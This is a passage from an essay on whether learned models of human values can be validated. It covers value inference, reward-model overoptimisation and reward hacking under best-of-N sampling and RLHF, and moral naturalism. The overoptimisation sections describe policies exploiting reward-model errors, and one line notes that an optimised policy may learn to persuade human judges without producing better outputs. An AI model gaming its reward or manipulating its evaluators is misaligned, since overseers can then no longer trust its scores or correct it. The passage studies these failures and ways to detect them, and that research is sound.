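Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns behaviour, so a natural reply is to examine the person's mind as well. They consider this with an example about poker. Alice has a strong hand, but Bob has been playing so confidently that he may have a stronger one. She calls his bet. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and think, from his confidence, that she will lose. Her action is the same in both cases, although her rewards are opposite.

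If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below half. But the code would tell us which version she was only if the variable named "chance of winning" really represented that chance, and signals in a brain aren't labelled. Neuroscientists have to identify a value signal by what it does, for instance by whether it is stronger for the options that people go on to choose. This already assumes that people tend to choose what they value.

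The evidence still counts against some accounts. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) cites many neuroscience studies to support the view that the mind computes expected values in a common currency of subjective value. If that is right, the third row of the table is false of people, because they do not choose purely by fixed habits. The second row is harder to exclude, because someone who reversed the sign of the values could also reverse the sign of the signal.

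Response times have a similar use. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time will tell*, note that nobody can infer preferences from noisy choices without assumptions about how the noise is distributed. They prove that response times can replace those assumptions if the times meet a simple condition, which standard models of choice satisfy. This fits the kidney studies, where Boerstler and colleagues found that participants took longer when they departed from their usual answer. Response times are therefore evidence of how close a decision was. But a respondent with reversed values and a reversed planner would be slow on the same pairs, so inferring the direction of her preference still requires assuming that she tends to choose what she values.

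### What people say about their own mistakes

Researchers can also ask people which of their choices were mistakes. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked participants whether they wanted their decisions to satisfy various axioms of rational choice, which are general rules of consistency such as transitivity. The participants then chose between lotteries, and anyone whose choices broke a rule they had endorsed could reconsider. Many revised their choices to fit the rule, which suggests they regarded the original choices as mistakes.

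Other experiments give less support to the axioms. In *The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes*, participants endorsed the axioms significantly less often than in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, and those who violated one were more likely to keep their choice and give up the axiom. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes two studies in which participants often kept choices that violated an axiom, and reports criticism that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design may exaggerate the axioms' appeal. The number of "mistakes" a researcher finds therefore depends partly on how she asks about them.

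The method would work well for the order effect, because hardly anyone who learned that they had favoured the first patient on the page would defend doing so. It would also be informative about heavy drinkers, because some respondents would defend passing them over and others might be embarrassed. In both cases, people's statements provide evidence that their choices alone do not. Treating a statement as more authoritative than the choice it corrects is a normative assumption, which is reasonable when people understand the question and have nothing to gain by their answer. But someone who says that drinking should not matter may only want to seem fair, and her choices may show her values better than her statement does.

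### Inferring values as people do

People seem to infer each other's values successfully all the time, so the negative result seems too strong. One way to imitate this ability is *Bayesian theory of mind*, which combines observed behaviour with prior information about someone's beliefs and values. In de Font-Reaulx's example, Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it.

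Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance Ben would take the can if he likes anchovies and a 2% chance he would take it by mistake if he does not. An observer who starts out 50% confident that Ben likes anchovies should be about 96% confident after seeing him take it. An observer who has heard that he hates them, and starts at 1%, should end up at about 20%. The same action leads them to opposite conclusions because they had different prior information.

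That information may be good evidence, but the observers must also assume that Ben usually takes what he wants and seldom misreads labels. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people's judgements about one another often agree, and explain this by the assumptions that people share. Predictive success does not confirm these assumptions, since the reversed account predicts equally well. Bayesian theory of mind therefore uses evidence efficiently but takes its central normative assumption from ordinary human practice. It is likely to be more reliable in familiar situations, where that practice developed, than in strange ones.

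The meaning of "value" may give us a good reason to reject the reversed account in extreme cases. Perhaps "value" just means whatever leads people to pursue some things and avoid others, in which case anyone who says that the respondent in the second row values early deaths is misusing the word. Nobody should seriously doubt that people who choose to save lives generally value life. But the meaning of "value" does not determine whether a particular pattern, such as passing over heavy drinkers, comes from a value or a bias. A researcher validating a kidney model has to settle many such questions, and each answer changes what she will say the respondents value.

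### Cases on which nobody has an attitude yet

Even if researchers could infer values correctly from everything people have done and said, that record would not cover most possible situations. de Font-Reaulx calls this the *value generalization problem*. He values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had the opportunity to show it. Statistical methods can fill some gaps, as when a music service predicts that a listener will like an unfamiliar band because similar listeners do. These methods work less well when what someone wants depends on her personal circumstances, and they have no relevant data when an outcome has no precedent.

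His solution is to infer values from other values. He is confident that a relative of the French president, whom he has never met, does not want a scorpion in their bedroom, because it would threaten their health, which they presumably value. More formally, the value of an outcome is its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to the expected value of other outcomes, given what the person believes. Suppose Miriam values having flu at −50 and avoiding it at 0, and believes that a vaccination would cut her risk from 10% to 4%. The vaccination is then worth 0.06 × 50 = 3 to her. If she learned that she was already immune, it would be worth nothing. A model that only recorded her preference for vaccination would not predict this change.

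A model that represented why each respondent gives priority to patients who have waited a long time could predict whose answers would change if a new treatment made waiting painless, even before anyone had judged such a case. But the model would first have to learn each respondent's reason, and their judgements about existing patients may fit more than one.

People's other values also can't be used to infer their judgement of a new case when it concerns something they value for its own sake. Suppose a future transplant could add 100 years to a patient's life. With a weight of 0.1 per year, the kidney model would give this patient 10 points for those years, more than it gives for 16 dependants. Respondents who have only compared gains of 10 or 20 years may never have considered whether each further year counts as much as the last. Their other values may not settle this either, if extra years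 of life are among the things they value most basically.

The model's developers could ask people directly. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes how a robot can detect which features the human data leave underspecified and ask people about those. A kidney model could flag the 100-year transplant in the same way, and the answers would provide new judgements to fit and test it on. But if people sometimes construct their judgements in response to the question, as Landy and colleagues think, the answers may not reveal an attitude they already held.

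People's values can also depend on false beliefs. De Font-Reaulx imagines someone who values smoking only because he thinks it hardly affects his health. A model could predict what he wants now or what he would want if he knew the facts. Evidence can help with either prediction, but it cannot determine which one an AI system should act on.

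## What happens when a system optimises the model

The kidney model in the earlier example overrates patients with three or more dependants because its survey included no such patients. They are rare, so the model could still predict almost all judgements about random pairs of patients. But if a hospital gave each kidney to the highest-scoring of 100 patients, it would often pick someone with three or more dependants, because the mistake raises their scores.

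Reward models face the same problem, because developers use them to find or produce high-scoring outputs. In *best-of-N sampling*, a language model writes N answers to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that this needs no extra training, but that a larger N can make it easier to find answers that exploit the reward model's errors. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the language model (called the policy) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle repeats many times, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original policy.

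In these uses, unlike in an ordinary held-out test, the reward model has to be accurate on the outputs it scores highest. Those outputs are unusual and include a disproportionate share of its overestimates.

### Choosing the best of 100

Let V be an output's true value, meaning the value that the people being modelled would give it. The example does not assume that these people are morally right. The output's score is V + E, where E is an error independent of V. Both V and E are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

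Error and value have equal variance, so for a random pair of outputs, the difference in error is larger in magnitude than the difference in value half the time. In half of those cases, the two differences have opposite signs and the score ranks the pair wrongly. Its accuracy is therefore 75%.

Now take 100 outputs and keep the one with the highest score. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing by true value would give an expected value of 2.5. Scores have a variance of 2, and hence a standard deviation of about 1.41, so the highest score averages about 3.5. Value and error contribute equally to this on average, which leaves an expected true value of about 1.8. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal variables with a mean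 of zero:

expected true value = score × variance of V / (variance of V + variance of E)

Selection with this 75% accurate model achieves about 70% of the gain that perfect selection would. However, the model's error averages zero across all 100 outputs but 1.8 for the selected output. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the general point that an unbiased estimate stops being unbiased once someone selects the case with the highest estimate. A developer who judged the system by its reward scores would think it was twice as good as it is.

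The model is also less accurate at ranking the outputs most likely to be chosen. Among 100 outputs, the two highest scores are usually close together, and the model ranks those two outputs correctly only about 60% of the time.

### When the gain disappears

Normally distributed errors are rarely very large. Suppose that one output in 1,000 has a quirk that gives it an enormous score whatever its true value, and that the other errors are unchanged. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain such an output, so the model's accuracy is still about 75%. The table shows the expected true value of the chosen output.

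| Number of outputs | Chosen by true value | Chosen by score, normal errors | Chosen by score, with rare enormous errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

With 1,000 outputs to choose from, 63% of the winners have the quirk. With 10,000, nearly all of them do, and the winner is no better on average than an output picked at random. A held-out test would hardly distinguish the models in the last two columns.

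Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Errors are *heavy-tailed* if the probability of an error exceeding a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential as that size grows. If errors are heavy-tailed and true values are not, an extremely high score is most likely to come from one huge error and an ordinary true value. They show that if such errors are also independent of true value, and some further conditions hold, the expected true value of outputs scoring above a threshold falls back to the average over all outputs as the threshold rises. If errors are sufficiently light-tailed and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value instead rises indefinitely.

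The usual penalty for moving away from the original policy does not solve this problem. With heavy-tailed errors, outputs with huge scores are uncommon but not extremely rare, so a policy can greatly raise its average score by producing them slightly more often. The penalty is small because the policy has changed only slightly.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. Their directed search for high-scoring text found only modest scores. This is mildly reassuring about those two models, but Kwa and colleagues' light-tail results also assume that errors are independent of true value, which they think is false in practice.

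Even when scores have light tails, picking the highest-scoring output can fail if the scores of bad outputs vary more than those of good ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows this for questions with checkable answers. Suppose half of all answers are correct and scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for incorrect ones. A correct answer outscores an incorrect one 67% of the time. But three quarters of the answers that score above 3 are incorrect, so picking the highest-scoring answer from a large enough sample will usually give a wrong one.

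### Measuring overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues measured what happens as optimisation continues. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model to label pairs of answers instead, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell, an effect they call *overoptimisation*.

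They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which is zero when the policy is unchanged and grows as its outputs become less like the original ones. For best-of-N sampling it equals log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 3.6 when N is 100. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score was approximately

best-of-N: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy and the method. In the first formula, α gives the initial rate of improvement and β determines how soon it reverses. The gain peaks at d = α/2β. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the peak is at d = 2.5, or about the best of 1,400 outputs, and by d = 5 the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This is good evidence that the pattern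 is regular, at least in their setting.

If the errors had been independent and normal, the gold score would have kept rising, as in the third column of the table above. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores even after people stop finding them better. The kidney model makes the same kind of mistake about dependants.

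These experiments used GPT-3 models, but newer work finds related patterns. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that, in models that control robots, selection increasingly favoured overestimated actions as N grew. Choosing at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely to be picked, helped only modestly.

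Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a given amount of preference data allows developers to optimise. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Their theory implies that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation brings no benefit and risks overoptimisation. More data helps slowly. If the gain is proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases it by only about 40%. The square-root formula fitted the experiments well, though for the smallest proxies log M without the square root did about equally well. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law with human preferences or by actually training a policy.

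### What benchmarks predict

Developers mostly validate reward models by their accuracy on held-out comparisons. *RewardBench* (2024) turned this into a public benchmark in which each prompt has a better and a worse answer, and the reward model should score the better one higher. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), has 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unseen requests from real users. Most prompts have one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. The best reward model in the comparison scored 84.1%, and leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original benchmark.

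These scores are weak evidence of how well a model represents moral values. Five of the six sections test factual accuracy, mathematics, following precise instructions, staying on topic and treating equally good answers alike. The sixth, on safety, tests whether the reward model prefers answers that correctly comply or refuse, and Malik and colleagues kept it conservative where users might disagree. They also chose tasks with verifiable answers over people's preferences, which they considered too subjective. This choice makes the labels more reliable but leaves out many of the questions developers need a model of human values for.

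Malik and colleagues also checked whether benchmark scores predict how useful a reward model is. They had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers on tests of mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other skills. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87. In reinforcement learning with 17 reward models, however, the benchmark only helped identify the weak ones. Reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies if they suited the policy. When the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, or had learned from different kinds of prompts, the results were much worse, even for some of the top scorers.

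Other studies find that a reward model's accuracy poorly predicts the results of RLHF. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between top reward models' scores on the original RewardBench and the quality of the policies trained with them. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement was below 0.4, and sometimes negative.

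Checking a reward model's reasons may help. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write a rationale before giving a verdict. On one benchmark, the accuracy of their verdicts correlated at 0.366 with the results of RLHF, while a score based on both verdicts and rationales correlated at 0.947. All the models were between 73% and 76% accurate, so accuracy was unlikely to predict much. Still, the result fits the earlier argument that a model with the wrong reasons can do well on familiar cases but fail on new ones, which optimisation quickly produces.

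### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the gap between a reward model's accuracy and its training results. Accuracy depends only on how the reward model ranks outputs, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart their scores are. Suppose a policy usually writes one of three answers, and the reward model scores them 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499. The ranking may be perfect, but the scores are so close that training barely changes the policy. Razin and colleagues prove that training becomes very slow when the scores of a policy's likely outputs have low variance.

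They tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, again using a reward model in place of human judges. Five of the six reward models differed in how much of their training data came from the policy's own outputs. The sixth ranked everything perfectly, but they had compressed its scores. The table shows four of the six.

| Reward model | Accuracy on a standard dataset | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Variance of scores |
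|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's outputs | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.63 |
| Half and half | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.56 |
| Trained only on the standard dataset | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.31 |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

The perfectly accurate reward model improved the policy more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the true improvement, while accuracy correlated negatively. The average of accuracy and variance had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from six reward models, one of which was designed to be accurate but uninformative, so they illustrate the theory but don't show how often the problem occurs in practice. Accuracy also matters more in longer training, because inaccurate reward models eventually lead to overoptimisation. In best-of-N sampling, a perfectly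 accurate reward model is always optimal, because the method uses only the ranking of responses.

The first three rows matter more for validation. The model that scored highest on the standard dataset was the least accurate on the policy's own outputs, and Razin and colleagues found that such reward models trained policies poorly and tended to cause overoptimisation. A developer who relied on the standard dataset would have picked the wrong one of the three. The right reward model also depends on the policy, because the same reward model may give widely spread scores to one policy's likely outputs and similar scores to another's.

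Some errors in a reward model can even help training. Shang and colleagues consider a policy that often writes a mediocre answer and rarely the best one. With correct rewards, training first makes the mediocre answer more common and can then stall there for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer a very low score, the policy moves directly towards the best answer. Errors about outputs that the policy almost never produces make little difference. The proofs assume a simplified policy, but they show that a training result is weak evidence about whether a reward model represents people's values, because a less faithful model can train a better policy.

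### Checking the optimised outputs

A reward model that developers will optimise therefore needs a further test, in which people judge the outputs that optimisation produces. Random outputs are not a good substitute. In the example with rare enormous errors, 400 random outputs would most likely include none with the quirk, whereas about 250 of 400 outputs that each scored highest in a sample of 1,000 would have it.

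For this test, a developer can show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from the original policy and one from the optimised policy, without saying which is which. If the reward model scores the new answer higher by 1, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people will prefer it 73% of the time. If they prefer it only 55% of the time, the real difference is about 0.2, and most of the apparent improvement is error. With 400 comparisons, the margin of error on the 55% is about five percentage points, so the test would easily detect the gap from 73% but could not confirm any improvement.

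Developers need to check more than once, because further training changes the outputs. In the same example, developers who checked only the best of 100 would find a real gain of 1.6 and could not tell from that result that the gain would halve at 1,000. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the point after which more optimisation reduces true reward the "hacking threshold". Developers can locate it only by measuring true reward, or something close to it, at several stages. If the reward model's scores keep rising while people's preference for the new outputs levels off or falls, developers should stop optimising or retrain the reward model.

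Retraining on fresh judgements can postpone the decline. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by splitting a training run of total distance d into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same, each stage adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

d(α − β log d + β log k)

The benefit of retraining is the last term, βd log k, so going from one stage to ten helps as much as going from ten to a hundred. Retraining does not remove the loss from selecting on ordinary noise, which is part of α. Gao and colleagues derived this from their formula but did not test it.

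At each stage, developers still have to hold some of the fresh judgements out of the retraining, and those judgements need to come from people. Gao, Razin, Shang, Aouad and their colleagues all used a reward model in place of human judges, so their results show how well one model tracks another under optimisation. Human judges vary more and make their own mistakes, and an optimised policy may learn to persuade them without producing better outputs.

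## The naturalist case for prediction and explanation as the test

The tests described so far can support the prediction and explanation claims. A moral naturalist might also treat the same results as evidence for the moral claim. If people's judgements respond to moral properties as a thermometer responds to heat, we might learn something about what is right from a good enough model of those judgements.

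This requires more than the idea that values are natural. Almost everyone in the debate can accept that a person's values are psychological states, which researchers can study as they study memory or fear. Anti-realists usually want to account for morality in naturalistic terms too, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An error theorist could help build a kidney model that met all of Sotala's criteria. Such a model would support the explanation claim, but unless moral properties are also natural and connected in some way with what people judge, it would not bear on how much a dependant *ought* to count.

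In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) illustrates the gap between recognising justice and caring about it with David Hume's "sensible knave", who cheats whenever it suits him. The knave doesn't care about justice, but he can tell just institutions from those that only seem just, because his schemes depend on it. A model fitted to his choices would represent his values accurately and give justice no weight, while a model fitted to his honest answers about which acts are just could be a good guide to justice. A naturalist who wants to learn about moral properties should therefore treat people's judgements as measurements and ask how accurate they are.

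### From judgements to moral properties

Railton and two other naturalists, Richard Boyd and Frank Jackson, developed their views long before anyone built a model like Delphi. Their work still suggests an argument for treating such a model as moral evidence:

1. Moral properties are natural properties, and they have effects.
2. Those effects include human moral judgements, which moral properties partly regulate.
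3. We should believe in whatever the best explanation of our evidence posits.
4. The model that best predicts and explains people's judgements provides the best explanation of them.
5. So what that model represents is evidence about moral properties.

Premise 3 is the usual reason for believing in electrons. Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, points out that scientists regularly redesign their measuring procedures using theories about things nobody can observe, and that this improves their science. That improvement would be hard to explain unless the theories were at least roughly true. However, the premise supports belief only in what the best explanation needs. If a purely psychological explanation of the kidney judgements is just as good, the premise gives no reason to add moral properties.

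Premise 4 is false as it stands. A thermometer on a sunny wall might read 3 degrees too high every clear afternoon. A model fitted to its readings will learn to output 23 on those afternoons when the air is at 20, and it will score better on held-out readings than a model that outputs the true temperature. The best predictor of the readings therefore reproduces the thermometer's errors, and it need not represent temperature at all if the date, hour and cloud cover predict the readings well enough.

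A model that explained the readings might represent each one as the air temperature plus 3 degrees for sunshine, and anyone who wanted the temperature could then subtract the 3 degrees. But nobody can tell from the readings alone which part is error, just as nobody could tell from the kidney choices when every respondent saw patient A first. Meteorologists identify the error using a second thermometer in the shade and a theory of how sunlight heats instruments. To use a learned model as moral evidence, a naturalist likewise needs something besides people's judgements to separate the part of them that follows moral properties from the rest. That requires an account of what moral properties are and how they affect us.

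### Railton on interests and social feedback

Railton gives the most detailed account of such effects. He thinks a realist about any subject must show both *independence* and *feedback*. Independence means that the thing exists, with definite features, whether or not anyone believes in it. Feedback means that we interact with it in ways that shape what we perceive, think and do.

Railton starts with what is good for one person. Lonnie is travelling abroad, feels miserable and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie with complete knowledge of himself and his surroundings and no faults of reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so drinking them is in Lonnie's *objective interest*. Facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make this true, and the advice of Lonnie-Plus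 only reflects those facts.

The same facts can gradually change what Lonnie wants. If he buys a bottle of 7-Up because the brand is familiar, he will feel better, and after this happens several times he may come to want clear drinks whenever he is ill, without ever learning why. Railton calls this the wants/interests mechanism. He accepts that it is unreliable and that people can live their whole lives without recognising some of their most basic interests. But it supports some predictions, for instance that people will agree most about what is desirable where they are most alike and where trial and error works well.

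Railton then extends the account to morality. He holds that an act or practice is right to the extent that it is rational from a social point of view, meaning that a fully informed judge who counted everyone's interests equally would approve of it. A society that discounts one group's interests departs from this standard and creates a potential for unrest. Members of the group may become alienated or demoralised even while everyone, including them, believes the society is just. Their discontent can later lead people to see the society as unjust and to change its norms. The injustice has then helped to cause the judgement that the society is unjust, as premise 2 requires.

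Railton finds three patterns in history that fit this mechanism. Moral norms have come to cover more people, from the tribe to the whole species. Moral thinking has become more closely tied to human interests and less to divine commands or codes of honour. Norms have come closest to social rationality where nearly everyone has similar interests and can harm others, as with aggression, theft and broken promises. Norms about hierarchy and duties to unrelated people have been further from it. Railton calls his accounts "sketchy, one-sided, simple-minded". He does not claim steady progress, and notes that plantation slavery in the Americas emerged late in history and lasted for hundreds of years.

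The patterns are evidence, but another theory could also explain them: groups may simply get their interests recognised when they become powerful enough to cause trouble. Railton's mechanism works best for groups that can organise, and he admits that children and future generations cannot, so any pressure on their behalf needs a separate explanation. If unrest is what corrects moral judgements, the correction is biased towards groups that can organise, and a model fitted to the corrected judgements will reproduce that bias.

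The theory also implies that some judgements are much better measurements than others. Railton expects poor results where no solution protects everybody's most basic interests, as in kidney allocation. A model's agreement with people about theft would therefore count for more, as moral evidence, than its agreement with them about who should get a kidney. Railton also concedes that the historical evidence does not show whether social rationality means maximising the total benefit or also taking its distribution into account, and the right weights for life-years and dependants could depend on which it means.

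In one respect, Railton's view makes explanation much more important than prediction. He argues that if the best explanation of a common intuition gives no significant role to mechanisms that push towards socially rational outcomes, we should question that intuition, however firmly we hold it. If respondents pass over heavy drinkers only because of an old stigma, including the stigma would make a model of their judgements more accurate and its explanation more complete. It would also give a naturalist a reason to reject the resulting verdicts.

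Critics have also attacked the idea of a fully informed adviser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the worry that someone who knew everything might be depressed or even mad, and would be so unlike us that their advice would have little to do with our good. Railton can partly answer this because he holds that facts about Lonnie, not the advice, determine Lonnie's interests, but he then needs another way to identify those facts.

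### Boyd on causal regulation

Boyd and Railton are Cornell realists, who compare goodness to health. Healthy people share no single look or feeling, and "healthy" has no simple definition in physical terms. Doctors recognise health by its typical causes, such as food and the absence of disease, and its typical effects, such as energy and long life. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the Cornell view, goodness is a similarly complex natural property. Pleasure and honesty contribute to it, and it typically leads to human flourishing and political peace.

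Boyd combines this with a theory about what words refer to. As *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* explains, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam had argued that a word like "water" refers to the substance that causes people to use the word as they do, rather than to whatever fits a description in their minds, such as "the clear liquid that fills the oceans". Boyd thinks "good" likewise refers to the natural property that *causally regulates* its use. On his view, people have to discover what goodness is rather than settle it by definition, so the view escapes G. E. Moore's open question argument, which targets definitions of "good" in natural terms.

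If "good" refers to whatever regulates our use of the word, then a learned model that correctly identified what regulates that use would have identified goodness. This would be the most direct argument from the explanation claim to the moral claim.

However, Boyd's own account of science suggests that people's moral intuitions are good evidence only if the moral beliefs behind them are already approximately true. He argues that scientific methods depend heavily on existing theories, and are reliable only to the extent that those theories are already roughly true. He thinks chemistry had no rational method until chemists arrived at the roughly correct idea that matter is made of particles. A trained scientist's intuitions are likewise reliable because the theories behind them are roughly true.

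Held-out accuracy cannot show that the human judgements are reliable. A model could accurately predict how physicians who believed in the four humours would diagnose their patients, and still be a poor guide to disease. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Boyd's answer to sceptics, which is that science also relies on background beliefs, so an objection to relying on them in ethics would count against science too. That is a fair reply, but scientists can also point to vaccines that work and bridges that stay up, and a naturalist needs comparable results in ethics. Railton tries to supply some with his evidence about unrest, but a high rate of agreement with more human judgements would not be a result of this kind.

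Some philosophers doubt that moral properties are anything like the properties that scientists study. In *Cornell Realism, Explanation, and Natural Properties*, Oliveira and Perrine see a tension between believing that everyday moral claims are usually true and knowable and believing that they describe features of the world that fit a scientific outlook. Cornell realists try to resolve this tension by treating moral claims as claims about ordinary natural properties. Oliveira and Perrine argue that this approach depends on an assumption that is unlikely to be true. If they are right, premise 1 is doubtful, at least in Boyd's version.

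### Jackson on mature folk morality

Jackson's view gives human judgements a different role. In *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), he argues that they tell us which properties our moral words are about. His method, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in detail, has three steps:

1. Collect the platitudes that people accept about morality, such as "if something is good, you have a reason to pursue it" and "virtuous character traits are good".
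2. Replace each moral word with a variable, so that the second platitude becomes "v character traits are g". Together, the sentences now describe a network of roles without using any moral words.
3. Investigate which natural properties fill those roles. Whatever fills the role of g is goodness, just as H2O is water because it fills the role that everyday beliefs give to water.

Jackson uses the platitudes of *mature folk morality*, which is what current moral opinion would become if people removed its inconsistencies and argued out their disagreements. Today's opinions cannot serve as the platitudes because many of them conflict. A model fitted to people's reflective judgements might approximate mature folk morality. Jackson also allows that goodness may have no short description. Baldness is a natural property even though nobody could list all the arrangements of hair that count as bald,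 and goodness could be equally hard to summarise. A neural network may therefore represent goodness better than a formula with a few weights.

But a model like Delphi, fitted mostly to verdicts on cases, would leave out much of what Jackson needs. His platitudes connect goodness with reasons, virtues and obligations, and a list of acts labelled "wrong" does not contain those connections. Researchers also cannot test a model on judgements from a mature morality, because that morality does not exist yet. They could record how people's verdicts change after discussion and test whether a model predicts the changes, but they would have to assume that later discussions will go in the same direction.

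It is also unclear what would make a morality mature. If a mature morality is merely the one that people end up with, it may be a bad one. If it is the one they would reach by reasoning well, Jackson's account needs a standard for good moral reasoning, which is the sort of norm it was meant to explain. Jackson also concedes that his theory leads to relativism if people's views never converge, and he can only hope that they will.

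Jackson argues separately that moral properties are natural. Two situations that are alike in every natural respect cannot differ morally. An act is therefore wrong if and only if its combination of natural features is on a complete list of the combinations that wrong acts have. Having a combination on that list is itself a natural property. Jackson concludes that this property is wrongness, because he thinks that properties which necessarily go together are identical. Critics reply that having three sides and having three angles necessarily go together too, but seem to be different properties. Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show which combinations are on the list, or that having one of them affects anyone's judgements.

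### Does psychology explain the judgements by itself?

Gilbert Harman challenged premise 2 in *The Nature of Morality* (1977). He argued that our own psychological attitudes explain our moral beliefs, so we don't need to mention moral facts. In the kidney model, for example, a respondent's weights for life-years and dependants, plus some noise, account for her choice of patient A. Adding that A really ought to get the kidney does not change the probability of any answer, so it cannot improve the model's score. Temperature is different, because it would be hard to explain why all the thermometers in a city rise together if we didn't mention heat.

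Nicholas Sturgeon, another Cornell realist, replied that moral facts do explain our judgements. On his account, Hitler's evil was a natural feature of his character. It explains what he did, and what he did explains why we think he was evil. If he had not been evil, he would have acted differently and we would not judge him as we do.

Harman's side can respond that hatred and cruelty, together with our horror of them, explain the same things without the word "evil". A naturalist will say that Hitler's evil consisted in such hatred and cruelty, so mentioning them does not leave evil out. Railton makes a similar point about valence, an atom's capacity to combine with others. Physicists can explain valence by the structure of atoms, and chemists can still use it to explain reactions. He also shows how an "ought" can belong in a causal explanation. A roof may collapse under snow because its rafters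 ought to have been thicker, which just means that a roof of that design needs thicker rafters to carry that load.

These replies work if moral properties are natural, but they don't show that moral properties are natural. Physicists could investigate the link between atomic structure and valence, whereas the link between cruelty and evil is itself in dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers who make challenges like Harman's now direct them only at non-naturalists, which is a significant concession. It also means that the argument cannot start from judgement data alone. If someone fits a model and finds that weights and noise predict every answer, the result doesn't show whether Harman or Sturgeon is right, since both would expect it.

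Railton's example of social unrest serves the naturalist better than the example of Hitler, because it does not begin with anyone's moral beliefs. Researchers could estimate how far a society's institutions discount each group's interests and separately ask people how just those institutions are. They could then check whether discounting predicts later discontent among groups that rated the institutions equally just. If it did, the property that Railton identifies with injustice would have effects that moral opinions do not explain. This would check moral judgements in roughly the way a second thermometer checks the first. A sceptic could still say that frustrated interests cause the discontent and that calling them an injustice adds nothing.

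### Two planets and two perfect models

Even if natural properties regulate moral judgements, they may not be the same properties everywhere. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons based their best-known objection on this possibility, adapting a thought experiment of Putnam's. Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the clear liquid in the rivers is a substance called XYZ instead of H2O. People there also call it "water", and they are not mistaken when they say "I have a cup of water", because their word refers to XYZ.

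Moral Twin Earth differs from Earth in its morality. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) explains the argument by supposing that our use of "right" is regulated by whether an act maximises happiness. We can then suppose that on Moral Twin Earth it is regulated by whether an act honours commitments to people. The inhabitants otherwise use "right" and "wrong" as we do, to praise, to blame and to decide how to act.

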